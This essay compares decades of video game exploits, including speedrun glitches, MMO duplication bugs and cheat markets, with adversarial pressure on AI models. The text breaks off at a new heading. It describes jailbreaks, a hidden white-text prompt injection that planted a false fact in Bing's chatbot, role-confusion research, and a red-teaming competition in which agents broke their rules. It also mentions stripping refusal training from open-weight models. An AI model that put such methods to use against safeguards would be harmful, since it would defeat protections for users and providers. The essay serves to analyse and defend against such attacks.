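# What decades of video game exploits show about adversarial pressure on deployed AI models

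## What players do to games and users do to AI models

An exploit is a way of using a system that its designers did not intend and that benefits the user. Players have hunted for exploits in video games since the 1980s, and they still find new ones in games from that decade. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a test of how fast AI agents can finish games, mentions a bug in *Super Mario Bros.* that a player discovered 40 years after the game's release. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users have looked for ways around the restrictions that companies build into AI models. Both groups exert adversarial pressure, which is a sustained effort to make a system do what its makers forbade or never thought of. How well the history of game exploits applies to AI models depends on who these people are, what they can access and what they lose when an attempt fails.

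### Three groups of players

Speedrunners compete to finish a game in the shortest time. They keep public leaderboards, and a runner who claims a record uploads a video of the run as proof (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024, *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*). The rules vary by category. A "100%" run must complete everything in the game, a "glitchless" run must mostly follow the route the developers planned, and an "Any%" run may reach the ending by any means. Any% therefore rewards glitches, which are software faults that players can see or trigger. The runner SethBling reached the end of *Super Mario World* in 45 seconds without completing a level. He jumped and threw objects in exactly the right places to set certain numbers in the console's memory, and a fault then made the console skip to the closing credits.

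Speedrunners want records and the respect of other runners. They own the console and the cartridge, so they can inspect everything, and if an attempt fails they lose only the time it takes to start again. Other players rarely mind. In *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six players, a very small sample, and found that they objected to exploits that made the game worse for someone else.

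Exploits usually do harm other players in an MMO, a massively multiplayer online game. Players share a lasting world that runs on the company's servers and usually has its own economy, and those who exploit it are after wealth. The classic exploit is duplication, which uses a fault to create items or money from nothing. Players can then sell the proceeds outside the game. In-game currencies already had exchange rates with real money, according to 2009 slides by the software-security consultancy Cigital. An endorsement on O'Reilly's page for the book *Exploiting Online Games* adds "cold, hard cash" to the hacker's older wish to understand a system and get past its defences. These players cannot change the company's records directly, so they work through their own copy of the program and the messages it exchanges with the server. According to Ten Ton Hammer's *Book Review* of the same book,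 the worst outcome is usually a banned account. Companies had sued few people for hacking an MMO, the review adds, and arrests were even rarer.

The third group makes or buys cheats, meaning outside software or hardware that gives a player information or abilities the game withholds. In shooting games, the two common kinds show opponents through walls and aim the weapon automatically. Most people in this group rent what a specialist has found instead of searching themselves. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 80 cheat-selling websites have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. Customers want to win, makers want the subscription money, and both run the game on computers they own. Game companies respond with anti-cheat, the software and procedures that block cheats, detect them and ban their users. A ban can apply to the serial numbers of a player's hardware,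 so opening a new account does not get around it. Sellers face limited legal risk, since cheating in games is a crime in South Korea and China but not in most countries, and several sellers kept trading after studios sued them.

### "The client is in the hands of the enemy"

An online game consists of two programs. The client runs on the player's machine, draws the scene and takes the player's commands. The server runs on the company's machine and holds the shared state, including where everybody is, what they own and who has died. *How to hack an MMO* (Koster, 2008) explains why designers call the client "enemy territory". Koster, the lead designer of the early MMO *Ultima Online*, thinks the phrase may have started with Kelton Flinn, another online-game designer.

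Suppose a game company encrypts every message it sends to the player. The client on the player's computer has to decrypt each message before it can draw anything, so the company has to supply the key as well. A player can wait until the client has decrypted a message, then read the contents from the computer's memory. Encryption therefore only raises the skill an attacker needs.

Koster describes how the *EverQuest* server sent each client the position of every monster in the zone, including those out of sight, and a hack turned the data into a map. Koster also describes games in which the server checks each movement and sends back a correction when a player walks into a wall, but an altered client can discard the correction. *Asheron's Call* kept a small part of each character's movement on the client to reduce delay. Eldin writes in *KNOW YOUR ENEMY* that one guild used this to cut out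 spell animations, so its members cast spells instantly.

The remedy is to keep secret information only on the server. If the game lies in spotting a rare herb among ordinary plants, the two should look identical in the client's data. Designers often decline to do this because it uses bandwidth and lengthens loading times. It may be impossible in a fast shooting game, where an opponent can round a corner before the client could get their position from the server. In an interview with USENIX, an association for computing professionals, the security specialist Gary McGraw called the amount of checking a server should do a trade-off and said the market had so far been content with none. Koster suggested that the hardest world to hack would have a completely open client, because its designers would then have to put everything that matters on the server.

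### Hosted models, open weights and two kinds of attack

A hosted model, which users reach only through its provider's servers, comes close to Koster's ideal. The client is little more than a text box. The provider keeps the model's parameters (the numbers set in training that determine its answers) and the records of use. A cheat that shows opponents through walls has no obvious counterpart, because altering the text box reveals nothing. But users still control the text they send, and they can exploit the model with that alone.

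A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its provider trained or configured it to refuse. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports a harmless case. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT which team would win the American college basketball tournament. ChatGPT would not make a forecast, so Riedl used a jailbreak prompt and eventually got an incorrect prediction that Gonzaga University would win.

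In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's purpose. Riedl also tried something similar. He listed Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment, among his "notable friends" on his own web page, in white text on a white background that a casual visitor wouldn't see. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim. Riedl had planted a false fact rather than a command, but it reached the model in the same way. A model receives the user's request and the web page as one run of text, and has to work out whose authority each part carries. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes research on failures to do this, which the researchers call "role confusion". When they removed an attack's stylistic cues but kept its meaning, the average success rate in their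 dataset fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that the models judged a passage's authority partly by its style.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and alter it, including the parts of its training that make it refuse. Unlike with a hosted model, no provider can monitor the user or ban their account. Speedrunners similarly have full access to the machine running their game. An article from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, argues that well-resourced adversaries are more likely to modify a model of their own than to fight a provider's improving safeguards. If so, the people who jailbreak hosted models may be an unrepresentative sample of attackers that leaves out some of the most serious ones.

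The early attackers looked much like glitch hunters. PsyPost reports on interviews with 28 people who were attacking language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Many worked in machine learning or security, but others were artists, and one had worked on a cannabis farm. Many did it for fun. Alex Albert, a student who ran a website for jailbreaks, told Metz that a successful one felt "like you just unlocked that next level". OpenAI said at the time that it learned from people who pushed its models' limits, but would warn or suspend users who kept breaking its policies, and might ban them.

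### The parts of adversarial pressure

Adversarial pressure on a system depends on five things: how many people try to exploit it, how many attempts each person makes, what they gain if they succeed, what they lose if they fail, and how quickly a successful method spreads.

Far more people perform known tricks than go glitch hunting, which means searching for new ones, so it is easy to overstate how many people are looking for exploits. One participant in an online discussion of speedrunning guessed that 95% of the community simply practises runs. The cheat market is similarly divided, with a few makers and tens of thousands of customers. Likewise, the number of people who use jailbreaks would be a poor estimate of the number who invent them.

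How long an attacker keeps trying depends on both the reward for success and the loss from failure. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *R* the gain from a success and *c* the average loss from a failure. Trying is worthwhile, on average, as long as *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts, the reward has to exceed 999 times the loss from a failure. For a speedrunner who loses a minute at each restart, the reward has to be worth more than about 17 hours, and a record may well be. For an MMO player who risks an account built up over a year, almost nothing would be worth it, unless most failures go unnoticed and *c* is therefore small. The formula leaves out enjoyment, and some attackers enjoy trying enough to gain even from failed attempts. Defenders can lower *p* by fixing faults, raise *c* by banning players, and lower *R* by shutting down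 the trade in stolen goods.

How quickly people share a successful exploit determines whether it is used once or many thousands of times. Speedrunners post videos, but Forward and colleagues note that much of the detailed knowledge stays in private chat channels. Eldin's source thought that only about five people in the guild knew the *Asheron's Call* hack. On Albert's website, by contrast, visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. OpenAI, like anyone else, could read the results.

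### Who has compared the fields

In the 2000s, security writers treated online games as an early case of a general problem. McGraw's USENIX interview grouped game companies with vendors of other software that runs across many machines, and Ten Ton Hammer's reviewer reported that people in the field considered MMOs a "bellwether".

The comparison with speedrunning came later. *SpeedRunners*, a 2024 talk at the South African security conference BSides Cape Town, drew parallels between runners' methods and those of security professionals. In March 2025, an essay credited only to "a Senior Cyber Engineer", *Speedrunners are vulnerability researchers, they just don't know it yet*, was shared on the forum Hacker News. It argued that glitch hunting is both reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and vulnerability research (searching for security holes).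 One reader dismissed the essay as marketing for a startup.

In the forum replies, one reader objected that activities can share a skill and still be different, as hunting and photography are. Someone who helped make the fastest tool-assisted speedrun of *Super Metroid* answered that the activities under discussion are sometimes the same. In a tool-assisted speedrun, players use software to prepare their inputs in advance, and this one exploits a timing fault to take complete control of the program. Others pointed out that old console games lack the protections of modern software, and that the game players who most resemble security researchers are the cheaters in competitive online games. Both points limit what speedrunning alone can teach about a system whose owner is defending it.

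Academic work has been more careful. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, by computer scientists at Bristol, sorts 237 Mario glitches by type of software weakness. It describes runners' techniques as similar to those of offensive security, with different goals, and notes that the two communities have stayed apart. At the University of Birmingham, Collins and colleagues class cheating as a "man-at-the-end" attack, in which the attacker owns the machine. Marius Muench, a member of that team, says in the university's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* that security researchers have largely ignored the economy around cheats. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), presented at the security conference Black Hat, treats anti-cheat as a software defence worth studying for its own sake. All of this work concerns games and conventional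 software, not AI models.

Writers on AI have mostly used the idea of a game without drawing on the history of video games. In December 2022, Willison described getting round ChatGPT's refusals as a game and doubted that OpenAI could ever close off the workarounds. Willison (2026) noted that, by June 2026, Anthropic was still saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, though somebody had found a narrow one. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) presents an arcade game in which people jailbreak models, built to study the strategies they invent. When Metz asked, Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society did offer a historical precedent, but it was the telephone hackers of the 1950s.

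*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the widest comparison. It traces speedrunning, computer hacking and the exploitation of *Minecraft*'s player economy to the same habit of ignoring what a system appears to be and manipulating its parts. The essay discusses AI only briefly, to explain why automated search finds solutions its designers never imagined. In that discussion, as in *SpeedrunBench*, the AI does the exploiting. Far less attention has gone to using the record of game exploits to anticipate how people will exploit AI.

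### Four views

These writings, and others on games or on models, support four views of what the history of game exploits implies for AI. Few people hold any of them in exactly this form. Each view combines arguments by authors who wrote mostly about one field, and who usually did not draw the inference from games to models themselves.

- A large enough crowd with enough time finds every way in, as speedrunners appear to have done with the games they love most, and AI companies should expect the same.
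- Rewards and rules matter more than bugs, because what players can gain from a fault, and what the operator does about it, determine the damage, as the economies of MMOs show.
- Defenders can make attacks rare and expensive without ever making them impossible, which is roughly what the better anti-cheat systems achieve.
- Games are a poor guide to AI models, because a model accepts any text at all and its weaknesses lie in what it has learned, where no programmer can find the faulty line and correct it.

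## The view that a large enough crowd finds every way in

Speedrunners have found ways to skip most of several famous games, in some cases more than twenty years after the games came out. These discoveries might suggest that no system can hold out against enough people with enough time. Kotaku Australia ended its report on one of them by saying that "given time and persistence, very little is impossible in games". The speedrunning crowd is large. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) report in *We Call This Controller Skip* that Speedrun.com, the main leaderboard website, has 2.4 million registered users and hosts over 5.4 million runs. Probably few of those users are glitch hunters.

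The claim that a crowd finds some exploit in every system is easy to confuse with the claim that it finds every exploit in a system, but the two need different evidence.

### What speedrunners exploit

Forward and colleagues took their 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki. The glitches occur in four games. The oldest is *Super Mario Bros.*, from 1985, and the newest is *Super Mario 64*, from 1996, with *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World* in between. They matched each glitch to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes, and sorted the entries into broader groups.

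Faults of time and state make up 45% of the glitches. In these, the game does things in the wrong order or keeps a value it should have cleared. For example, if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in one level of *Super Mario Bros.*, he starts his next life climbing a vine that isn't there. Another 19% arise in situations the programmers did not plan for, and 18% come from poor checking and handling of input and numbers.

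Fifty-eight of the glitches, about a quarter, belong to seven kinds that the catalogue lacks. A developer who checked only for the kinds in the catalogue would have missed this quarter of what players found. The most common of the seven is a badly drawn boundary, such as a wall that lets Mario jump onto a roof he should not be able to reach. In another kind, the game creates one impossible situation while correcting another. When Mario gets stuck inside a wall, the game pushes him backwards until he is free, so a player who turns him round at the right moment can bring him out on the far side. Forward and colleagues think boundary faults are unlikely in most other software, which has no walls, but that several of the other kinds probably occur there. Joseph Hallett, one of the researchers, says in the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers’ tricks could protect software from bugs, study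 finds* that there may be new kinds of bugs to look for in general software.

Nintendo's programmers got better at avoiding simple mistakes. Input faults account for half of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* but only 5% of those in *Super Mario 64*. Between the two games, the share of time-and-state faults rose from 28% to 54%. *Super Mario Bros.* has about 8,000 lines of code, while a reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000, so the later game had far more state that could go wrong. This is good evidence for the view, since it suggests that experience removes one kind of fault while complexity adds another. But the researchers judged each glitch by what it looks like on screen, without the source code. One of them also first sorted the *Super Mario 64* glitches, while another sorted those from the three older games, so part of the shift may come from a difference in judgement,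 even though the whole team later agreed on the labels.

### Two exploits, step by step

In *Super Mario 64*, a door in the castle basement stays locked until the player has 30 stars, but a yellow rabbit called MIPS appears in the basement once the player has 15. The player can get through the door early by catching the rabbit, standing with Mario's back against the door, and putting the rabbit down. The game checks Mario's position, which is valid, before he puts the rabbit down. Mario takes up more room with the rabbit than without it, so the game then moves him back a few pixels to make up the difference. It does not check his position again, and he passes through the door. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because something changes after a program checks a fact and before it relies on it.

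The clip was one in a long series of shortcuts. TASVideos (2026), a site that publishes tool-assisted speedruns, reports that the number of stars needed to finish the game fell from 70 to 16 with the rabbit, then to one, and then to none. Players still needed two keys. They knew that a certain underwater door would let them skip one, but the shape of the castle grounds seemed to put the door out of reach. According to TASVideos, a glitch that Tyler Kehne identified in 2015 led to a solution. The game stores Mario's position as one type of number and converts it to a smaller type when it checks for collisions. If Mario moves fast enough, the conversion cuts off part of the number, and the game checks the wrong place.

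The *Super Mario World* exploit goes much further, because the player ends up writing a small program. TASVideos hosts an explanation by the player who made an early tool-assisted version, and it works like this:

1. The player tricks the game into creating an object with an identification number that no real object uses.
2. The game looks up the instructions for this object, gets a wrong address, and starts running whatever it finds there. The address lies in a table that holds the position and picture of everything on the screen.
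3. The console's processor cannot tell positions from instructions, since both are just numbers. The player has already put a switch at horizontal position 76 and vertical position 24, and the switch's picture happens to be number 66. Read as instructions, these three numbers mean "jump to the place where the console stores button presses".
4. The player presses buttons on several controllers at once. The processor runs those numbers too, and they tell it to show the ending.

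*Super Mario World “Credits Warp”* (Bramus, 2015) describes the version that people first performed by hand, in which the positions of the objects trigger the credits directly. The runner Jeffw356 did it on an emulator (software that imitates a console) in 2014. The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes* reports that SethBling then did it on a real console, and a day later set a record of 4 minutes 49 seconds. The game was by then 24 years old. By June 2020 the record was 41 seconds, for a trick that people had once considered nearly impossible for a human, according to Kotaku Australia.

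### How glitch hunters search

*Glitch Hunting*, a guide on Speedrun.com, compares the search for glitches to a science experiment in which the hunter observes the game, asks a question, makes a guess and tests it. The guide's example is a small game called *Moomin's Tale*, in which a door is just beyond the longest normal jump. The hunter knew that some fruit lengthens jumps, and had noticed the character flicker between falling and landing when it brushed the edge of a platform. The hunter guessed that the character might be able to jump again from that edge, saved the game's state just before the gap and kept trying until the jump worked.

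A saved state is an exact copy of the game at one moment. A player can return to it at will, so a failed attempt wastes only a second or two and the next one starts from identical conditions, which people who attack a hosted AI model can't arrange. Hunters also work backward. They edit the game's memory to put the character past an obstacle, and they look for a way to get there by normal play only if the skip would be useful. Digital Trends' *How Zelda: Ocarina of Time speedrunners break the N64 in incredible new ways* reports that runners of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* have built tools that show how the game arranges its memory, and that they use emulators to follow its code one instruction at a time. This reverse engineering makes the hunt much more efficient than blind trial and error.

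Brute repetition can also find glitches. A contributor to the TASVideos forum thread *How to find glitches/bugs ?* recalls a *Mega Man* glitch so rare that a specially written bot needed weeks of random inputs to trigger it. But Forward and colleagues note that glitch hunters do not typically use the automated search methods that are standard in software security.

Players often find a glitch by accident and only later see a use for it, as Cook and colleagues point out. The hard part is then reproducing it. In 2015 a *Super Mario 64* player offered $1,000 to anyone who could duplicate one glitch (SiliconANGLE, *Mario 64 speedrunner offers $1k bounty to duplicate a glitch*, 2015). Some accidents may have a cause outside the game. Forward and colleagues mention a *Super Mario 64* runner who is believed to have been helped by a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in the console's memory.

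### Discoveries long after release

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks the bridge to the last part of the game. Players wanted to get past it early to skip a long treasure hunt. By August 2016 they had been trying for about five years and had offered a prize of at least $800, according to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*. That month two speedrunners got through in the high-definition remake, but neither knew how. In April 2017 one of them got through again while software was recording the controller's inputs. Others studied the recording and worked out a fairly reliable method, which Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* describes as lining up with a wall and sliding into the barrier at high speed.

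The slide depends on a trick that the original GameCube version does not have, so players of that version had to find another fault. *Speedrunners replicate 'Barrier Skip' glitch in The Legend of Zelda* (rawmeatcowboy, 2019) reported that they found one in July 2019, after a wait that Zelda Dungeon put at 17 years. Players fire so many arrows that the game runs out of memory and drops the barrier to make room.

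*Ocarina of Time* (1998) has the better-documented history. Most of the dates below come from *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina of Time Speedrun* (Scott, 2024).

- 2009: A glitch hunter finds a way to load several copies of the same room on top of one another.
- 2012: Two runners establish a route in which a door in the first dungeon leads to the final castle.
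- 2017: The runner Dannyb posts a video of experiments with duplicated rooms. The game crashes at one particular spot, and nobody can explain why.
- October 2019: Players discover that the game can go on using an object's address in memory after it has deleted the object, a fault that TechSpot describes.
- January 2020: On the 3rd, the glitch hunter MrCheeze uses software tools to show that this fault can lead straight to the credits. On the 15th he repeats it on a real Nintendo 64, Phenixx Gaming (2020) reports. The Any% record, which one runner had spent four years trying to bring under 17 minutes, soon falls from 16:58 to 12:59, according to Kotaku Australia.
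- January 2024: Another hunter explains the crash of 2017. Too many copies of solid objects overflow the space reserved for them and corrupt the room, and the right arrangement turns part of the floor into an exit to the final castle. In the category that bans the 2019 fault, the record falls from 12:57 to 10:52 in about five weeks.

The 2024 route combined a glitch the community had known about for 15 years with a crash it had watched on video for seven years. More people repeating the same jumps might not have helped, because the community lacked someone who understood the game's memory well enough to explain the crash. The tools and knowledge for that had built up slowly. The size of a crowd is therefore a poor measure of the pressure it puts on a system unless one also knows what its best members understand.

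Players sometimes search for exploits even when there is no reward. HotHardware's *Super Mario 64's Secret Door Is Finally Opened After 28 Years* reports that a player opened a door that was thought to require a modified game, using a method that saves no time.

### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 AI models

The closest thing AI has to this record is a competition in red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Gray Swan AI, which runs an online platform for attacking AI models, held it from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The targets were agents, which are models that can act through tools such as databases and online shops. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with rules for the agent and a forbidden result for participants to bring about. In one,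 the agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and the participant had to get hold of somebody else's records. The tools were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29. All 22 models, from eight developers, repeatedly broke their rules in every kind of forbidden behaviour tested. If the attempts had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 1,900 per scenario, and about 64 of them would have succeeded.

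The report calculates its attack success rate per session, which gives a higher average, 12.7%, than calculating it per attempt would. The rate was 5.7% when participants typed their attack straight into the chat and 27.1% for prompt injection.

The organisers then picked 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and after ten attempts most models were close to 100%. Unlike the first test, this one started from attacks already known to be good, so it shows what attackers can do once somebody else has done the searching.

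The report's argument is only about AI, not games. It concludes that the attacks succeeded because of weaknesses that many models share, not "rare edge cases". An attack that worked on one model often worked on others, especially those from the same developer, and attacks that beat the most resistant models tended to beat the weaker ones too. More capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance did not improve to match. On this account, developers cannot expect the problem to go away as models improve, and need to build additional defences. This is a milder position than the crowd view, since recommending more defences would make little sense if every defence were bound to fail.

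### From "every system so far" to "every system"

Large, expert crowds of players have missed important exploits for decades, which is evidence against the view that a large enough crowd finds every way in. In 2012, 2018 and 2023, *Ocarina of Time* still contained important exploits that players had not found. By November 2026 the *Super Mario Bros.* record was two frames, or about 0.03 seconds, from the theoretical best, according to ずんこ。 (2026), in *『スーパーマリオブラザーズ』RTA、Any％世界記録が更新！*. That limit accounts only for known techniques, so undiscovered ones may still lower it.

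The more modest claim, that a crowd finds some exploit in every system, has simple arithmetic behind it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is above zero, this approaches certainty as *N* grows, but the smaller *p* is, the larger *N* must be. With the 1.8 million attempts made in the competition, a one-in-a-million exploit would turn up 83% of the time, and a one-in-a-hundred-million exploit about 2% of the time. A "large enough" crowd could therefore be larger than any that will ever assemble. Real attempts are also not independent. Many people try the same ideas, which lowers the chance of success, and they learn from each other, which raises it.

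Glitch hunters also search some games much more than others. In January 2020 *Ocarina of Time* was the fifth most popular game among speedrunners (Kwiecinski, 2020, *Speedrunners Completely Break Ocarina of Time, Spawn Arwings from Star Fox*). Thousands of obscure games have never had a serious glitch hunt, and nobody knows how many of them would have survived one. Forward and colleagues similarly guess in a footnote that very few people still look for bugs in the 1980s spreadsheet *Lotus 1-2-3*. Glitches also make a game more fun to run, so hunters may gather around games that were already unusually breakable. Journalists write about skips that players found after years of trying, but seldom about skips that players gave up on. The Barrier Skip would have been one of the abandoned skips if the story had stopped in 2015.

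This bias weakens conclusions about software in general more than conclusions about the leading AI models. Those models are famous and already have a crowd probing them, so the most heavily searched games are the right comparison. The competition also avoided part of this bias by including models from eight major developers and reporting results for all of them, however well they did.

Still, 22 models is a small sample. Suppose that a fraction *q* of models would withstand a month of such attacks, and that the 22 were chosen at random. The chance that all 22 would fail is (1 − *q*)^22, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 13%, so the result is compatible with one model in eight being able to resist. Models from the same developer share weaknesses, so it may be fairer to count eight developers than 22 models, in which case *q* could be as high as 31%. The calculation applies only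 to models like those of early 2025, not to a model with a new kind of defence.

Speedrunners also have the advantage of a fixed target. Nintendo could not alter a cartridge after selling it, and Forward and colleagues observe that developers traditionally rarely fixed glitches in games. A company can change a hosted model whenever it likes, but whether this helps depends on how often an attack made for one model works on another. Games offer defenders some encouragement. The slide that beat the barrier in the remake of *The Wind Waker* did not work on the GameCube, and players took two more years to find a different method. The AI results are less encouraging, because attacks from the competition worked on two models that its participants had never faced, so attackers did not have to start over with a new model.

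The competition also left out most of what a company would normally do to defend itself. Participants had permission to attack, got immediate feedback, and could try as often as they liked without risking anything they owned. The prize fund of $171,800 comes to less than 10 cents per attempt. Under these conditions, which are close to those of a speedrunner at home, a persistent crowd broke every model it was given. Someone attacking a bank's AI agent for money would risk losing their account, and a bank employee might be reading the logs.

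## The view that rewards and rules matter more than bugs

The same exploit can do almost no damage or upset a whole economy. Designers of online worlds have seen both outcomes, and their experience supports the view that the damage depends mainly on how much players gain from an exploit and how long the operator lets it continue. Players seek profit, often through rules that each work as written. If this view is right, designers who cannot find every fault can still reduce the damage by limiting how much players can gain from any one of them.

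### Dolls and crystal balls

*Habitat* was an online world that Lucasfilm Games began building in 1985 for the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. In *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, Morningstar and Farmer (1990) describe the economy they helped design. Each new character received 2,000 tokens, plus 100 for every day the player logged in. Vending machines sold goods, and pawn machines were meant to buy them back for less. Prices varied between vending machines to encourage players to shop around. By mistake, one vending machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine across town paid 100. Another sold crystal balls for 18,000 tokens that players could pawn for 30,000.

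A few players noticed and spent hours carrying dolls across town until they could afford a crystal ball, then did the same with crystal balls. By morning at least three of them had hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and the game world's money supply had quintupled.

The money grew so fast because the players could reinvest it. Each trip with dolls returned a third more than it cost, and each trip with crystal balls two-thirds more. A player with 2,000 tokens and no limit on carrying dolls could buy a crystal ball after eight trips and would have over 270,000 tokens after another six. The main obstacle was carrying the goods, and *Habitat Anecdotes* (Farmer, 1988) mentions that the players bought boxes to hold them. If the machine had sold each player only one crystal ball a day, the same pricing mistake would have earned that player 12,000 tokens a day on crystal balls.

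*Habitat*'s server was supposed to check everything a player's computer sent it. The designers made exceptions in a few places where they thought cheating would do no harm, and players cheated in exactly those places. But perfect checking would not have stopped the doll trade, because every purchase and sale was valid and made at the listed price. The fault was that one machine paid more for dolls than another charged for them.

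The designers learned of it from a daily report on the database, and at first they suspected a software bug. They wrote to the two richest players, who answered that they had earned the money "fair and square" and would not explain how. The players told them after much pleading, and the designers corrected the prices. The newly rich players spent their tokens on treasure hunts for everybody else. Farmer adds that the player who devised the scheme later won an election for sheriff by a landslide.

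In Postrel's *Learning from Habitat*, Morningstar blames such surprises on "naive people believing that there are no holes" in their rules. Morningstar and Farmer concluded that designers should give up detailed planning, watch what people do and adjust. They did not recommend limiting how much players could gain from each rule, but *Habitat*'s operators once imposed something close to that. A machine sold wands for 1,000 tokens each that could teleport other characters away an unlimited number of times. Thieves waited for people to put their belongings down, teleported the owners away and took everything. The operators then limited the number of times a wand would work. Many players were outraged, because some had used the wands to rescue lost players.

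### The starbase exploit in *EVE Online*

*EVE Online*, a space MMO run by CCP Games, is a harder test for this view because its most damaging known exploit at the time came from a bug. Players in *EVE* form groups called corporations, which can build starbases to process minerals from moons. CCP's investigation, which CCP Lilith (2009) introduces in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*, explains the fault in detail.

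In a starbase, a reactor turns raw material from one storage silo into something more valuable, which a second silo collects. A control tower runs this chain once an hour. Moving items in the database is slow, so the programmers never put anything inside the reactor. Instead, a marker recorded whether the reactor had produced anything in the previous hour, and the second silo added an hour's goods whenever the marker was on. To save more time, the programmers had the tower skip any reactor with no inputs, assuming that such a reactor could never have started.

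However, a player could start a reactor normally and disconnect its inputs later. The tower then skipped the reactor, so the marker stayed on and the silo kept adding goods every hour without using any raw material. CCP classed this as a duplication exploit and fixed it by making the tower check every reactor.

In December 2008 CCP found 232 reactors in this state, 203 of them making the most valuable materials. They were in 178 starbases belonging to seven corporations, and three of those corporations took 88% of the profit. CCP estimated the total at 6.7 trillion ISK, the game's currency, with a range of 6 to 12 trillion to allow for reactors players had already shut down and for higher earlier prices.

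Players traded more than 964 trillion ISK on the market in 2008, so CCP described the exploit as at most about 0.7% of a year's trade. That figure somewhat understates the exploit's effect. The upper estimate of 12 trillion ISK would be 1.2%, although some of it came from earlier years. The trade total also counts an item again each time somebody resells it, which makes the exploit's share look smaller. Some goods were affected much more than the market as a whole. The price of the Deimos, a warship built with the affected materials, rose from around 85 million ISK to around 95 million after CCP stopped the exploit.

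#### When it began, and why it grew

CCP Games' posts about the Starbase exploit give several start dates. *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008) confirmed that the bug had been exploitable since February 2007, assumed that it dated from the launch of player-owned starbases on 24 November 2004, and found evidence of use since at least January 2008. The full report, two months later, kept the 2004 assumption and found small-scale exploitation before 2007, growth during that year, and exploitation on an industrial scale from late 2007 or early 2008. These dates are consistent, since the fault probably existed for four years and a few groups used it heavily for about one. Two players' reports from October 2005 also support the earlier origin.

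The bug stayed the same while the reward for using it rose. In late 2006 CCP introduced a way for players to invent advanced equipment, which raised demand for the materials and therefore their price. An expansion in December 2007 raised demand again. CCP thinks that before 2007 the cost of building and running starbases probably outweighed the gains from exploiting them on a large scale. This case is the best evidence for the view that rewards matter more than bugs, but it is not conclusive, because the exploiters may also have needed those years to understand the bug and build up enough capital.

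Growing demand also hid the exploit. The quantity of these materials on the market had been rising since 2005, so the extra supply looked like part of that trend. Prices fell during 2008 while quantities rose, which might have revealed the exploit, since growing demand alone should have raised prices. But prices can also fall when honest producers catch up with demand. The exploiters made detection even harder by putting their profits into other expensive goods.

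Once CCP understood the fault, it could find the exploiters with a single database query that listed every running reactor with no inputs that still reported output. A reactor working properly could not do this. Players worried that some exploiters had dismantled their starbases in time to avoid detection, but according to Massively's *CCP Games releases findings on EVE starbase exploit investigation*, the company also checked a backup from about a week before the news came out.

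CCP could have found the fault much sooner. Staff treated both reports from October 2005 as problems with one player's starbase, and closed a bug report on one of them when they could not reproduce the fault. They filed a third report, from October 2007, under exploits, but again dealt with it as one player's problem. Staff did not read the report that finally exposed the scheme until five days after it was submitted.

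### Cloned gold in *Ultima Online*

A duplication exploit in *Ultima Online*, which opened in 1997, spread much more widely than the one in *EVE*, whose exploiters had kept their method within a small group. Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, reports that an obscure bug let players clone gold at will, and that counterfeiting was rampant for the first several months and caused "extremely damaging" inflation. Simpson says that news of such a bug reached every subscriber within hours. The game had about 100,000 players, and often only one programmer understood the code well enough to fix it. Simpson concluded that players will always find exploits faster than the company can fix them.

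The total loss from an exploit is roughly *n* × *r* × *t*, where *n* is the number of people using it, *r* is what each of them gains per hour and *t* is the number of hours until somebody stops it. In *Habitat*, *n* was tiny and *t* was one night, but *r* kept growing. In *EVE*, *t* was long, but each reactor produced a fixed amount per hour and needed a starbase that cost money to run. In *Ultima Online*, many people counterfeited for several months, apparently with no limit on *r*. If Simpson is right about fixes, *t* will never be zero. A designer can't be sure of keeping *n* small either, but can cap *r* before anyone finds the exploit.

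*Ultima Online* also had trouble that involved no bug. The rules rewarded making clothes by improving a character's tailoring skill, so players made far more clothes than anybody wanted. One character kept over 10,000 identical shirts in a house. Hoarding on this scale made the database so large and slow that servers failed.

### Undoing the damage

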